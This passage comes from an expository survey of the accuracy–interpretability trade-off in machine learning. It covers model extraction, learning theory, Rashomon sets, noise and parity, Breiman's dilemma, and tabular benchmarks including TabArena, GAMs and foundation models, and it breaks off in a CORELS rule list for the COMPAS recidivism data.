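| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in the US Congress | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

The numbers of questions are averages over several runs. The extracted trees were also somewhat more accurate than the directly learned ones, though less accurate than the networks. Craven and Shavlik concluded that the extracted trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but they based this on counts of questions and symbols, not tests with readers. Because TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, it also works on other kinds of black box. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven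 (1996) later applied it to groups of networks and to networks that dealt with exchange rates and controlled lifts.

An extracted tree can meet the postulate as well as any other tree, but it describes the black box rather than the disease. At 94.1 percent fidelity, the tree and the network disagree about roughly six heart patients in a hundred, and nothing in the tree shows which six. The black box may also predict poorly. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted trees from a random forest that predicted the risk of diabetes. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, and this one had an F1 score of only 0.24 (the score combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of real cases caught, and its maximum is 1). A tree faithful to that forest would be a poor guide to diabetes, though it could help a doctor find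 out what was wrong with the forest.

Two models extracted from the same black box can also differ. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same forest and compared them in pairs, question by question. With 20,000 generated cases, their method put the same question in the same position 67 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for an older method. Even with their method, about a third of the questions would differ in another run.

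Black boxes trained on text or records of online behaviour are the hardest to copy in a short form, because thousands of attributes each contribute a little. Ramon and colleagues cite a model that predicts personal traits from 55,814 Facebook pages, of which the average user had liked 170. A rule about any one page applies to very few people, and a faithful copy of a text classifier can run to hundreds of rules. The researchers therefore group the pages or words into broader categories and write rules about those, so a rule can mention an interest in machine learning instead of one particular page. They found that these rules reproduced the black box's outputs better than rules about single pages or words. As with predicate invention, better concepts make the rules shorter, but people can use those concepts only if the categories mean something to them.

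## Does theory say that readable models must be less accurate?

The simplest argument that requiring a readable model reduces accuracy is that the requirement leaves a program fewer models to choose from. Let H be the class of all models that a program could produce, and let R be the readable models in H. The best model in R is also in H, so it can be at most as accurate as the best model in H.

The argument is sound, but it applies equally to any other restriction, such as a ban on models that include rainfall. It also compares the best model in each class, which a learning program may not find. The program has to choose a model based on a limited number of cases, and choosing well is easier when there are fewer models to choose from.

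### Approximation and estimation error

Learning theory therefore splits the error of a learned model into two parts:

error of the learned model = error of the best model in the class + excess of the learned model over the best one

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, and the estimation error is the learned model's additional error. Restricting the class can raise the approximation error but never lower it, though it often lowers the estimation error.

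Suppose a grower records four yes/no attributes of each soybean plant, including whether its leaves are spotted. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible kinds of plant, and we assume they are equally common. In seven of the eight spotted kinds, 80 percent of the plants have a certain disease. In the eighth spotted kind and all eight kinds with clear leaves, only 20 percent have it. One program learns a full table, with a separate diagnosis for each of the 16 kinds. Another learns a model that asks only whether the leaves are spotted, with one diagnosis for spotted plants and one for clear ones. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible full tables, including all four possible one-question models.

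The best full table gets 20 percent of plants wrong, because one plant in five is untypical of its kind. The best one-question model has the same error rate on 15 of the 16 kinds but gets 80 percent of the exceptional kind wrong, so its overall error is (15 × 20 + 80) / 16 = 23.75 percent. If only approximation error mattered, the full table would be more accurate by 3.75 percentage points.

Now suppose the grower has three plants of each kind, 48 in all, and each program goes by the majority. The chance that at least two of three plants are untypical is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, and a wrong verdict raises the error on that kind from 20 to 80 percent. The full table therefore has an average error of 20 + 0.104 × 60 = 26.2 percent. The one-question model bases each verdict on 24 plants and rarely gets one wrong, which adds only about 0.15 points to its error. With more data, the order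 reverses:

| Plants of each kind | Error of the full table | Error of the one-question model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 26.5% |
| 3 | 26.2% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 23.5% | 23.8% |
| 9 | 21.2% | 23.8% |

The result also depends on how much the restriction leaves out. If there were two exceptional kinds, the best one-question model would have an error of 27.5 percent, and the full table would already be more accurate with 48 plants.

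Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, worked out when to expect each outcome. They left interpretability undefined and assumed only that someone can sort the models in H into readable and unreadable ones without looking at the training data, using whatever standard suits the task and the audience. Requiring readability then means that the program searches only R, the readable models, for the one with the fewest training errors, instead of searching all of H. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, because people may disagree about which models are readable and may find some more readable than others.

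In their analysis, the estimation error depends on the capacity of the class. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases for which the class can match every possible set of labels. It is 16 for the full table and 2 for the one-question model. Ignoring constants, the standard upper limit on the estimation error is √(C/m), where C is the capacity and m is the number of training cases. If m is far larger than the capacity of H, both classes have little estimation error, so readability either reduces accuracy or makes no difference. If m is moderate, the readable class may have a much lower estimation error, and the readable model may be as accurate as the other or more accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore see no contradiction between studies that report a trade-off and studies that report that readable models do better.

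They add that the limit can shrink like C/m, without the square root, when some model in H is almost perfect for the problem. With 1,600 plants, the limit for the full table would then fall from √(16/1600) = 0.10 to 16/1600 = 0.01. No version of the one-question model is almost perfect, so its limit stays at √(2/1600), or about 0.035. The larger class now has the lower limit. In the soybean example, if every plant were typical of its kind, one plant of each kind would be enough to fill in the full table without a mistake, but the one-question model would still be wrong about one plant in sixteen.

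Requiring a model to be readable can also make it harder to find. For example, a set of three rules over n yes/no attributes, where each rule is a string of conditions joined by "and", is easy to read and takes few training cases to learn. But no program can reliably find a good set in time that grows only as a power of n, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. The task becomes manageable if the program first creates a new attribute for every combination "u or v or w", where u, v and w are attributes or their opposites. Any set of three rules is equivalent to a list of such combinations joined by "and", and programs can learn those lists quickly. However, 20 attributes give 40³ = 64,000 combinations, so the program needs more training cases, and the resulting list may be too long to read. Since both forms make the same predictions, readability here increases computing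 time and reduces accuracy only if the program has to give up early.

According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), theory alone cannot determine the right balance between approximation and estimation error before learning begins.

### The set of good models

In the framing of *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), accuracy and interpretability trade off only when no accurate model is interpretable. It therefore matters how many accurate models there are and how much they differ.

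Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), after a Japanese film in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same crime. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear formula, and several of the resulting formulas usually have errors within 1 percent of the lowest. Breiman also found that removing a random 2 or 3 percent of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same error.

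Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, built a theory on this observation. For a class H and a margin θ, the Rashomon set contains every model f in H for which

error(f) ≤ error(best model in H) + θ.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of H that belongs to this set. In the soybean example, each wrong verdict adds 60/16 = 3.75 points to the error of the full table. With a margin of 4 points, the Rashomon set contains the best table and the 16 tables that differ from it in one verdict, which makes 17 of the 65,536 models. One of the 17 is the best one-question model, whose only wrong verdict is on the exceptional kind.

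The larger the set of good models, the more likely it is that at least one of them is simple. Suppose that a complex class has 100,000 models, that 1 percent of them are good, and that the simple models are a random sample of the class. If there are 526 simple models, the probability that none of them is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a percent. If only 0.1 percent of the class is good, it takes about ten times as many simple models to get the same probability. Semenova, Rudin and Parr proved that if the simple class contains at least one good model, the lowest training error among the simple models will probably be close to the lowest error possible in the complex class.

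The three researchers acknowledge that simple models are not really a random sample, so they also proved a result that replaces random sampling with two other assumptions. The first is that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and the second is that a small change in a model causes only a small change in its measured loss. Under these assumptions, a Rashomon set with room for several separate clusters of models contains at least one simple model per cluster. The result relies heavily on the first assumption, which already provides a simple model almost as good as the best complex one. A larger set allows that simple model to be further from the complex one and gives the analyst more simple models to choose from.

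They concede that most of these conditions are hard to verify for real methods and data. Nobody can compute which models will do well on all future cases, so an analyst needs indirect signs. A survey by Rudin and colleagues, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), recommends running several very different algorithms, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If they all score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort. (If logistic regression is one of them, the search may already be over.)

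### Why noise favours simple models

Outcomes are noisy if cases with identical recorded attributes can have different answers. Two prisoners with the same record may leave prison on the same day, and one may find a job while the other commits a crime. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that such randomness leads to simple models in four steps:

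1. Noise makes the measured error of a model vary more from one sample to another.
2. The gap between training error and error on new cases therefore widens.
3. The analyst notices this gap on held-out cases and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are close to the best one, so an even simpler model may do as well.

The researchers proved the first step for several kinds of noise and supported the others with a mixture of theorems and experiments. When they flipped labels at random in four real datasets, the trees that did best in held-out tests were shallower. When they flipped up to a quarter of the labels in twelve datasets, the number of near-best trees rose on average with the noise. They also computed Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets and found that the ratios fell as the models became more complex. The analyst still needs the held-out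 test in the third step to show that small trees match large ones, because a high ratio among small trees does not show this. The researchers state that their support for the link between noise and large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental, and they have not proved a minimum effect.

Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, calculated how much simplification to expect. Suppose a model has error e, and someone then flips each label with probability ρ. The model is now wrong if it was right and the label flipped, or if it was wrong and the label stayed the same. Its new error is

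(1 − e)ρ + e(1 − ρ) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

The differences in error between models thus shrink by a factor of 1 − 2ρ, but the penalty of λ per leaf in the optimal trees described earlier stays the same. On average, the program therefore picks the tree it would have picked from the clean data with the larger penalty λ/(1 − 2ρ). For the eight soybean plants of the previous section, the best tree had four leaves at λ = 0.05 and two leaves at λ = 0.15. If someone flipped a third of the labels, a penalty of 0.05 would have the same effect as a penalty of 0.05 / (1 − 2/3) = 0.15 on the clean data, and the two-leaf tree would be the best choice on average.

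The same shrinkage enlarges the Rashomon set in the example with 16 kinds of plant. If every plant were typical of its kind, each wrong verdict would add 6.25 points to the error, so only the best table would fall within a margin of 4 points. With 20 percent of plants untypical, the set has 17 members. With 40 percent untypical, each wrong verdict adds only 1.25 points, so the margin allows up to three and the set grows to 697.

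The simple model is equally wrong about the exceptional kind in all three cases, but the mistake reduces its accuracy less when chance determines more of the outcomes. Someone who only wants predictions can reasonably ignore a small loss of accuracy, but a pathologist who wants to know how the disease works may not be able to.

Large Rashomon sets have other drawbacks. When many models are equally good, the program's choice among them reflects random variation in the data instead of a stable pattern, according to *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026). A readable model from a large set may therefore be accurate but only one of several reasonable descriptions of the data. A large set makes it easier to find a description similar to an expert's, as Michalski wanted, but the similarity is then weak evidence that the expert is right. Two equally accurate models can also give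 the same defendant different predictions, a problem that *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines.

Such sets are also hard to inspect. Programs can now list every near-best sparse tree for a dataset, but computing the exact set for neural networks is generally infeasible. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore uses a pool of trained networks instead, which leaves out any good models that the chosen training procedures don't produce.

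### The parity of n bits

For some patterns, no small tree comes close to the best model in accuracy. The imaginary disease that strikes spotted plants in cool weather and clear plants in warm weather is a small example of what computer scientists call parity. In general, each case is a string of n zeros and ones, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even.

A decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs 2ⁿ leaves to classify every n-bit string correctly. If the path to a leaf omits one bit, that bit can be 0 or 1, and changing it switches the count of 1s between odd and even. The leaf therefore receives as many odd strings as even ones and misclassifies half of them. Every path must test all n bits, and there are 2ⁿ combinations of values, so the tree needs 1,024 leaves for ten bits and more than a million for twenty. A tree that tests nine of the ten bits on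 every path has 512 leaves and is no more accurate than random guessing. If-then rules over single bits have the same problem, since ten bits require 512 rules with ten conditions each.

If the program also has the attribute "the number of ones is odd", a tree with one question and two leaves is always right. The pattern and the data are the same as before, and only the attribute is new. The accuracy lost by keeping a model readable therefore depends on which attributes the program can use.

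This obstacle remains when the labels are noisy. With one label in five flipped, the two-leaf tree is right 80 percent of the time, while the 512-leaf tree is still right 50 percent of the time. This is consistent with the results of Semenova, Rudin and Parr. Their assumption about close neighbours fails here because no small tree over single bits is close to parity.

The 64,000 combinations in the three-rule example made learning easier for the program but reading harder for people. An attribute such as "the number of ones is odd" helps with both, but a person or a program has to find it first. Predicate invention attempts to do this for relations. Until such an attribute is found, the analyst can use a readable model for part of the data. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) describes trees that classify some cases themselves and pass the rest to a black box. If the black box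 is accurate, passing it more cases reduces the error but leaves fewer for the readable model.

### Breiman's dilemma and the reply

The best-known claim of a general conflict is also in Breiman's 2001 paper. He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better, and advised analysts to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the result. His evidence included a comparison of forests with single trees grown by CART, a greedy program he had helped to develop. These are five of his ten datasets:

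| Data | Error of the forest | Error of the single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Glass fragments | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Soybean diseases | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| Printed letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |

The forest won on all ten. But as Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, the comparison shows only that forests beat trees grown by CART. CART's greedy search may have missed a more accurate tree of the same size, and computers in 1984 could not look for one. Rudin also thinks Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow, because it seems to have included only linear formulas and CART trees. A linear formula has to change a person's predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount for every year of age. In a GAM, the risk can fall with age and then level off, and the curve is still easy to read.

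Breiman had heard a similar objection when the paper appeared. In a comment printed with it, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac described a scorecard, a type of GAM, with 27 characteristics and 162 weights. It slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Hoadley's adjustments for different groups of customers did not raise its test score. Every version with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well, as one would expect from a large Rashomon set. Breiman answered that the company's method was an exception. Rudin holds that it is the norm, and that a large Rashomon set and an accuracy–simplicity trade-off generally do not occur together.

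Hoadley would not claim that the result held for every dataset. His account also suggests that it owed much to the characteristics that the company's analysts gave their models in place of raw account histories. In a typical project, they turned 24 original variables into hundreds of characteristics, such as how often in the past six months a customer had been more than two months behind on payments. Hoadley thought that some of these might be standing in for interactions that the scorecard could not express directly. The formula that combined the characteristics could be simple because people had already built part of the complexity into them, in a form that a loan officer could understand.

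### Which problems fit which argument

Rudin's reply applies mainly to noisy outcomes. Her example is a project, begun in 2007, to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes from dispatchers' notes and cable records going back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The simpler model also let the power company's engineers spot problems in the data, which led to better predictions. Reoffending and loan default are also noisy, since both depend on events that happen after the data are recorded. Boner and colleagues report that trees with 4 to 10 leaves match the accuracy of a black box on eight datasets about reoffending and loan default.

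Grote and Buchholz observe in *Shaking up the dogma* that most of the debate has been about such social predictions. Recognising objects in photographs is different, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin counts vision and language among the problems without noise, and accepts that large neural networks dominate there.

Breiman's figures fit this division only in part. The single tree is only 1.1 points worse than the forest on the diabetes data, where the forest misclassifies about a quarter of the cases, and 9 points worse on printed letters, where the forest is almost always right. But on the glass data the single tree is 8.4 points worse, even though the forest has an error of 22 percent. A high error rate can have causes other than noise, such as a small sample (the glass data covers only 214 pieces) or attributes that leave out relevant information.

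What counts as noise also depends on which attributes are recorded. Two soybean plants with the same symptoms may have different diseases, and their diagnosis then looks random until someone adds a laboratory test to the data. An analyst who finds that a simple model matches a black box has learned that the available attributes cannot support a more accurate model, but a new attribute might improve both models or only one of them.

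The endgame from Michie's laboratory had no noise, because the rules of chess determine the correct label for every position. Quinlan's tree was accurate with the help of attributes that people had designed for the task. The labels of handwritten digits are also almost certain, but digits are less favourable to a readable model because the attributes in Breiman's data were brightness values from a 16-by-16 grid. A single brightness value means little to a reader, and there is no attribute for a loop or a vertical stroke that a short rule could use.

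## How much accuracy do readable models give up on tabular data?

Researchers cannot determine from theory how much accuracy a readable model will lose on a particular dataset, so they have measured it. Michalski's group made one of the first measurements in 1986 by testing how far it could shorten the rules produced by its program AQ15 before they became less accurate.

### Shortening the AQ15 rules

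Michalski and colleagues tested the rule learner AQ15 on records from the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana. The records covered 148 lymphography patients with four possible diagnoses, 286 breast cancer patients classed by whether the cancer returned within five years, and 339 patients with a primary tumour in one of 22 locations. They trained AQ15 on a random 70 percent of each group, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results of four runs. They compared the full rule sets with two shorter versions. The first dropped every rule that covered only one training patient the other rules missed. The second kept one rule for each class, the one that covered the most patients.

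| Data | Rules kept | Number of rules | Conditions | Accuracy | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphography | all | 12 | 37 | 81% | 85% (estimate) |
| | more than one added patient | 10 | 34 | 80% | |
| | one per class | 4 | 10 | 82% | |
| Breast cancer | all | 41 | 160 | 60% | 64% |
| | more than one added patient | 32 | 128 | 66% | |
| | one per class | 2 | 7 | 68% | |
| Primary tumour | all | 104 | 551 | 39% | 42% |
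| | more than one added patient | 42 | 257 | 41% | |
| | one per class | 20 | 112 | 29% | |

For breast cancer, cutting the rules from 41 to two raised accuracy from 60 to 68 percent. (The researchers write that accuracy started at 66 percent, but their table lists that figure for the middle version, so they may have copied it from the wrong row.) For primary tumours, the mild cut raised accuracy slightly, but the severe one caused the ten-point loss mentioned earlier.

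The short rule sets worked because AQ15 did not require an exact match. With two rules left, many patients satisfy neither, so the program uses the partial-match score described earlier, which measures how closely a patient fits each rule. When a patient satisfies rules for both classes, each satisfied rule's score is the share of training cases it covers, and two scores a and b for the same class combine as a + b − ab. Suppose there are 200 training patients, and a new patient satisfies two rules for "no recurrence", covering 40 and 20 of them, and one rule for "recurrence", covering 30. The score for "no recurrence" is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.28 and the score for "recurrence" is 0.15, so the program predicts no recurrence.

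With one rule per class, the program in effect matches each patient to the most similar typical case, which works only if each class has one. In the full rule sets, a lymphography rule covered eight training patients on average, but a primary tumour rule covered little more than two, so no single primary tumour rule could replace the others.

The breast cancer result is less impressive than it looks. In the public copy of the data, 201 of the 286 patients had no recurrence, so predicting "no recurrence" for everyone would be right 70 percent of the time, more often than either the two rules or the five specialists. Both matching formulas favour the class whose rules cover more training cases, so the shorter rule set may have gained accuracy mainly by predicting "no recurrence" more often. Each run tested only about 86 patients, so the difference between 60 and 68 percent is about seven patients.

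### Rules with one attribute

*Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Robert Holte, 1993) tested rules that use only one attribute. Holte's program, 1R, builds a rule for each attribute by assigning every value the most common class among the training cases with that value. It then keeps the attribute whose rule makes the fewest errors. (On the eight soybean plants used earlier, rainfall, temperature and leaves tie with two errors each.) Holte compared 1R's rules with pruned trees from C4, a successor to ID3, on sixteen datasets that researchers often used as tests.

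The one-attribute rules (1R) were on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4's decision trees. Two datasets account for more than half of the total difference. 1R scored 67.6 percent and C4 99.2 on a chess endgame dataset, and they scored 81.0 and 97.5 on a small soybean dataset. Without those two, the average difference falls to 3.1 points. Holte's result was partly a criticism of the test datasets, since a benchmark on which one attribute does nearly as well as a tree is a weak test of the value of complex models.

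Marko Bohanec and Ivan Bratko's *Trading Accuracy for Simplicity in Decision Trees* (1994) presents a program that starts from a tree that describes a concept perfectly and finds the most accurate pruned version of every size. The user can then see how accuracy changes with each leaf and choose an acceptable trade-off. Trees for real-world data could shrink much further than trees for artificial data at the same loss of accuracy.

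*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a similar finding by the statistician David Hand, that simple models often reach over 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones on public benchmark data. Hand measured predictive power as the improvement over always guessing the most common class. If guessing has an error of 50 percent and the best model 10 percent, a simple model with an error of 14 percent achieves 36 of the possible 40 points of improvement, or 90 percent, but makes 40 percent more mistakes than the best model.

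### Additive models against black boxes

Most recent comparisons use GAMs, which are far more flexible than one-attribute rules. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, tested seven kinds of GAM and seven commonly used learning methods on twenty tabular datasets. They tuned each method extensively, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. This means only that readable models aren't always less accurate, and it would still hold if the GAMs had been less accurate on several datasets.

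In January 2026, Billa and colleagues published a study of sixteen readable methods that used many more datasets. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, the methods fell into a clear order, with explainable boosting machines (EBMs) first. Next came a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Linear models and single trees were in the lowest group. On the 79 datasets with a yes/no answer, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability formula, did badly, but the other methods were hard to tell apart. The choice of readable model therefore matters more when the answer is a quantity. The study included no black-box models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy any of the readable ones gives up.

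Sofie Goethals, David Martens and Theodoros Evgeniou compared readable and black-box models directly on about 90 classification datasets. INSEAD Knowledge's summary for managers, *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, reports that a readable model could replace the black box without losing accuracy on almost 70 percent of the datasets. The abstract of the research paper, *The Non-Linear Nature of the Cost of Comprehensibility* (2022), seems to report the opposite, with a trade-off on 69 percent of the datasets that is small in most cases and very large in a few. The two statements are compatible only if the summary counts small losses as no loss. It is safer to rely on the abstract, according to which readable models usually lose a little accuracy.

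Readable models may lose no accuracy in credit scoring. *GAM(L)A* (2022) finds that, on a credit dataset, generalized additive models (GAMs) match random forests and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, while linear models are significantly worse. Adding terms for pairs of attributes barely improved accuracy on that dataset, but it did help on a dataset of Boston house prices.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) provides one of the clearest estimates of the average loss, though only as a by-product of the study. It uses AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

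| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Four black boxes, averaged | 0.917 |
| GAM with smooth curves | 0.900 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

Replacing straight lines with curves closed half of the gap between the linear model and the black boxes. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the other half to interactions between attributes, since their GAM had no terms for pairs of attributes. Only eight of their thirteen real datasets were classification problems, and they left out datasets with mostly yes/no attributes. They also averaged the results of the four black boxes, so an analyst who picked the best one for each dataset would probably see a larger gap.

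### Foundation models and the TabArena leaderboard

Black-box models have since improved. For many years the strongest methods for tabular data were boosted trees, which must be trained from scratch on each new dataset. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on a very large number of artificial tables. Given the labelled and unlabelled rows of a new table, it predicts the missing labels without further training. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes one such network with 213 million learned weights. Each of its predictions depends on both the network and all the labelled rows, so it produces no separate model of the new table that someone could print out.

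Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a public leaderboard that now covers these models, boosted trees, EBMs and linear models. They manually examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51 that posed a real prediction problem and had between 500 and 250,000 training cases. They rank the models by Elo, the chess rating system. A model with a 400-point lead should beat its rival on about 91 percent of datasets. A random forest with standard settings has a fixed rating of 1,000.

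*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard as it stood at the end of October 2026, with 99 entries. In the table below, "tuned" entries combine several versions of a model with different settings. The last column shows how far, on average, the lowest error on a dataset is below the model's error.

| Entry | Kind of model | Elo | Distance from the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
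| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned | boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost, tuned | boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM, tuned | GAM with pairs | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| EBM, standard settings | GAM with pairs | 1,192 | 22.2% |
| LightGBM, standard settings | boosted trees | 1,184 | 21.3% |
| Random forest, standard settings | many trees | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model, tuned | weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

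With standard settings, the EBM and LightGBM perform about equally. Tuning helps LightGBM much more, and tuned LightGBM should beat the tuned EBM on about 71 percent of datasets. The best foundation model should beat the tuned EBM on about 98 percent. Rudin and colleagues' statement in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that most algorithms perform similarly on tabular data applies to the methods of 2021, before the foundation models. By mid-November 2026 the leaderboard had 109 entries, and according to Neuralk-AI, foundation models still led it.

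Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so a model that always loses narrowly gets a very low rating. The last column gives a better idea of the size of the differences. As a rough conversion of the averages, if tuned LightGBM had an error of 100 on a typical dataset, the lowest error would be about 83, and the error would be roughly 87 for Kumo-Tabular, 104 for the tuned EBM and 125 for the linear model. The EBM is therefore only slightly less accurate than boosted trees, but its error is about a fifth higher than that of Kumo-Tabular, the best foundation model. The linear model's error is more than two-fifths higher than Kumo-Tabular's.

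For linear models, the loss again depends on the task. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes tests on later periods and on new groups of cases. Its ratings imply that tuned LightGBM beats a tuned linear model on about 75 percent of classification datasets and 90 percent of regression datasets. None of BeyondArena's 41 entries is an EBM.

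The foundation models' lead is also an average. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a mean score over 49 classification datasets of 0.854 for TabPFN, an early model of this kind, and 0.828 for XGBoost. But in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), which covers eight medical datasets, XGBoost beats the later TabPFN-3 on both collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759. Foundation models can also miss patterns that are simple to describe. In Neuralk-AI's own tests, only three models solved eight-bit parity, the problem on which small trees fail.

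### Datasets with a large gap

An average loss of a few points can come from small losses on every dataset or very large losses on a few. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports results separately for seven datasets. It uses macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Data | Logistic regression | Single tree | XGBoost | XGBoost's lead over the better of the two |
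|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who leave | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Forest types | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Phases of a gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

XGBoost leads by 0.061 on average, but by less than 0.05 on five of the seven datasets. The forest and gesture data account for two-thirds of its total lead. The forest data has 581,012 rows, and learning theory predicts that a more complex model has little estimation error with that many cases. Trying only one readable model can greatly exaggerate the loss in accuracy. On the car ratings, logistic regression loses 0.616, while a tree loses only 0.042.

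Interactions between attributes can produce gaps just as large. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested several GAMs on hourly bicycle rentals. A linear model had a typical error of 142 rentals, an EBM with one curve per attribute had 100, and an EBM with added terms for pairs of attributes had 49. The hour of the day presumably affects rentals differently on working days and weekends. On a diabetes dataset, by contrast, the three models had AUCs of 0.825, 0.829 and 0.831. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that GAMs lose accuracy where interactions among many attributes dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small.

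TabArena probably understates how large the accuracy gaps can get, because Erickson and colleagues excluded data generated by a fixed function. That rule would exclude chess endgames like Quinlan's and Holte's, where one-attribute rules fell 32 points behind. The exclusion was reasonable, since few users need to predict such data, but it means the results describe noisy problems in business and medicine better than problems with exact answers.

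### How large the readable models were

The comparisons also use different standards of readability. The INSEAD summary has the strictest standard, based on the view that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes, so an EBM with dozens of curves would not have qualified. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to six levels of questions because deeper ones often have hundreds or thousands of nodes, but six levels still allow 64 leaves. They also counted nearest neighbours as readable. This method predicts from the most similar training cases, which is easy to explain, but the model consists of the whole training table.

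In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) altered the last layer of a foundation model so that every prediction is a weighted average of the training labels. The altered model performed as well as other foundation models on 55 datasets. A user can see which past cases counted towards a prediction and how much, which helps in checking it. But the model is still a black box in the sense used here, because the weights are computed by a large neural network that nobody can write out as rules or curves.

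The EBM on the TabArena leaderboard may not count as readable either. Erickson and colleagues fit eight versions of each model, each on a different seven-eighths of the training data, and average their predictions. A tuned entry then combines several such groups. Averaging the scores of eight GAMs gives another GAM, because their curves can be averaged point by point. However, the eight versions may use different pairs of attributes, so the combined model can have many more terms than any one of them. Averaging probabilities instead gives a model that is no longer exactly a sum of curves. A hospital that wanted a single set of curves would have to accept somewhat lower accuracy than the leaderboard shows.

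Elhadri and colleagues call their model, XNNTab, "fully interpretable". It is a neural network whose final step adds up learned features, and a second program then looks for a short rule to describe each feature. XNNTab scored 0.634 on the gesture data, almost as high as XGBoost, and each rule has only two or three conditions. But the model keeps its accuracy on these datasets by becoming too long to read in one sitting, with an average prediction using 32 features on the gesture data and 115 on the forest data. The researchers also concede that they can't always find a rule for a feature.

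Koike objects that even ordinary EBMs are hard to check, because no expert could compare the irregular jumps in their curves and heat maps with existing knowledge. His alternative, BAM, adds up fifteen smooth hills or valleys, each over two attributes. On the bicycle data, its error was 66 rentals, compared with 100 for separate curves and 49 for the EBM with pairs. In *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024) studied bicycle traffic data from four cities and also found that readable models ranked higher for interpretability predicted less accurately. They found no such relationship among black boxes. The accuracy that users give up depends on how much simplicity they ask for, and only experiments with people can show how much simplicity they need.

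### The COMPAS score and a rule list

The best-known dispute over readable models concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its owner keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their COMPAS scores and a record of whether the police arrested them again within two years. Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues used this data to test CORELS, a program that searches for the best possible short list of rules. It produced the following list, in which each rule applies only if those above it do not:

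- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest.
- If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
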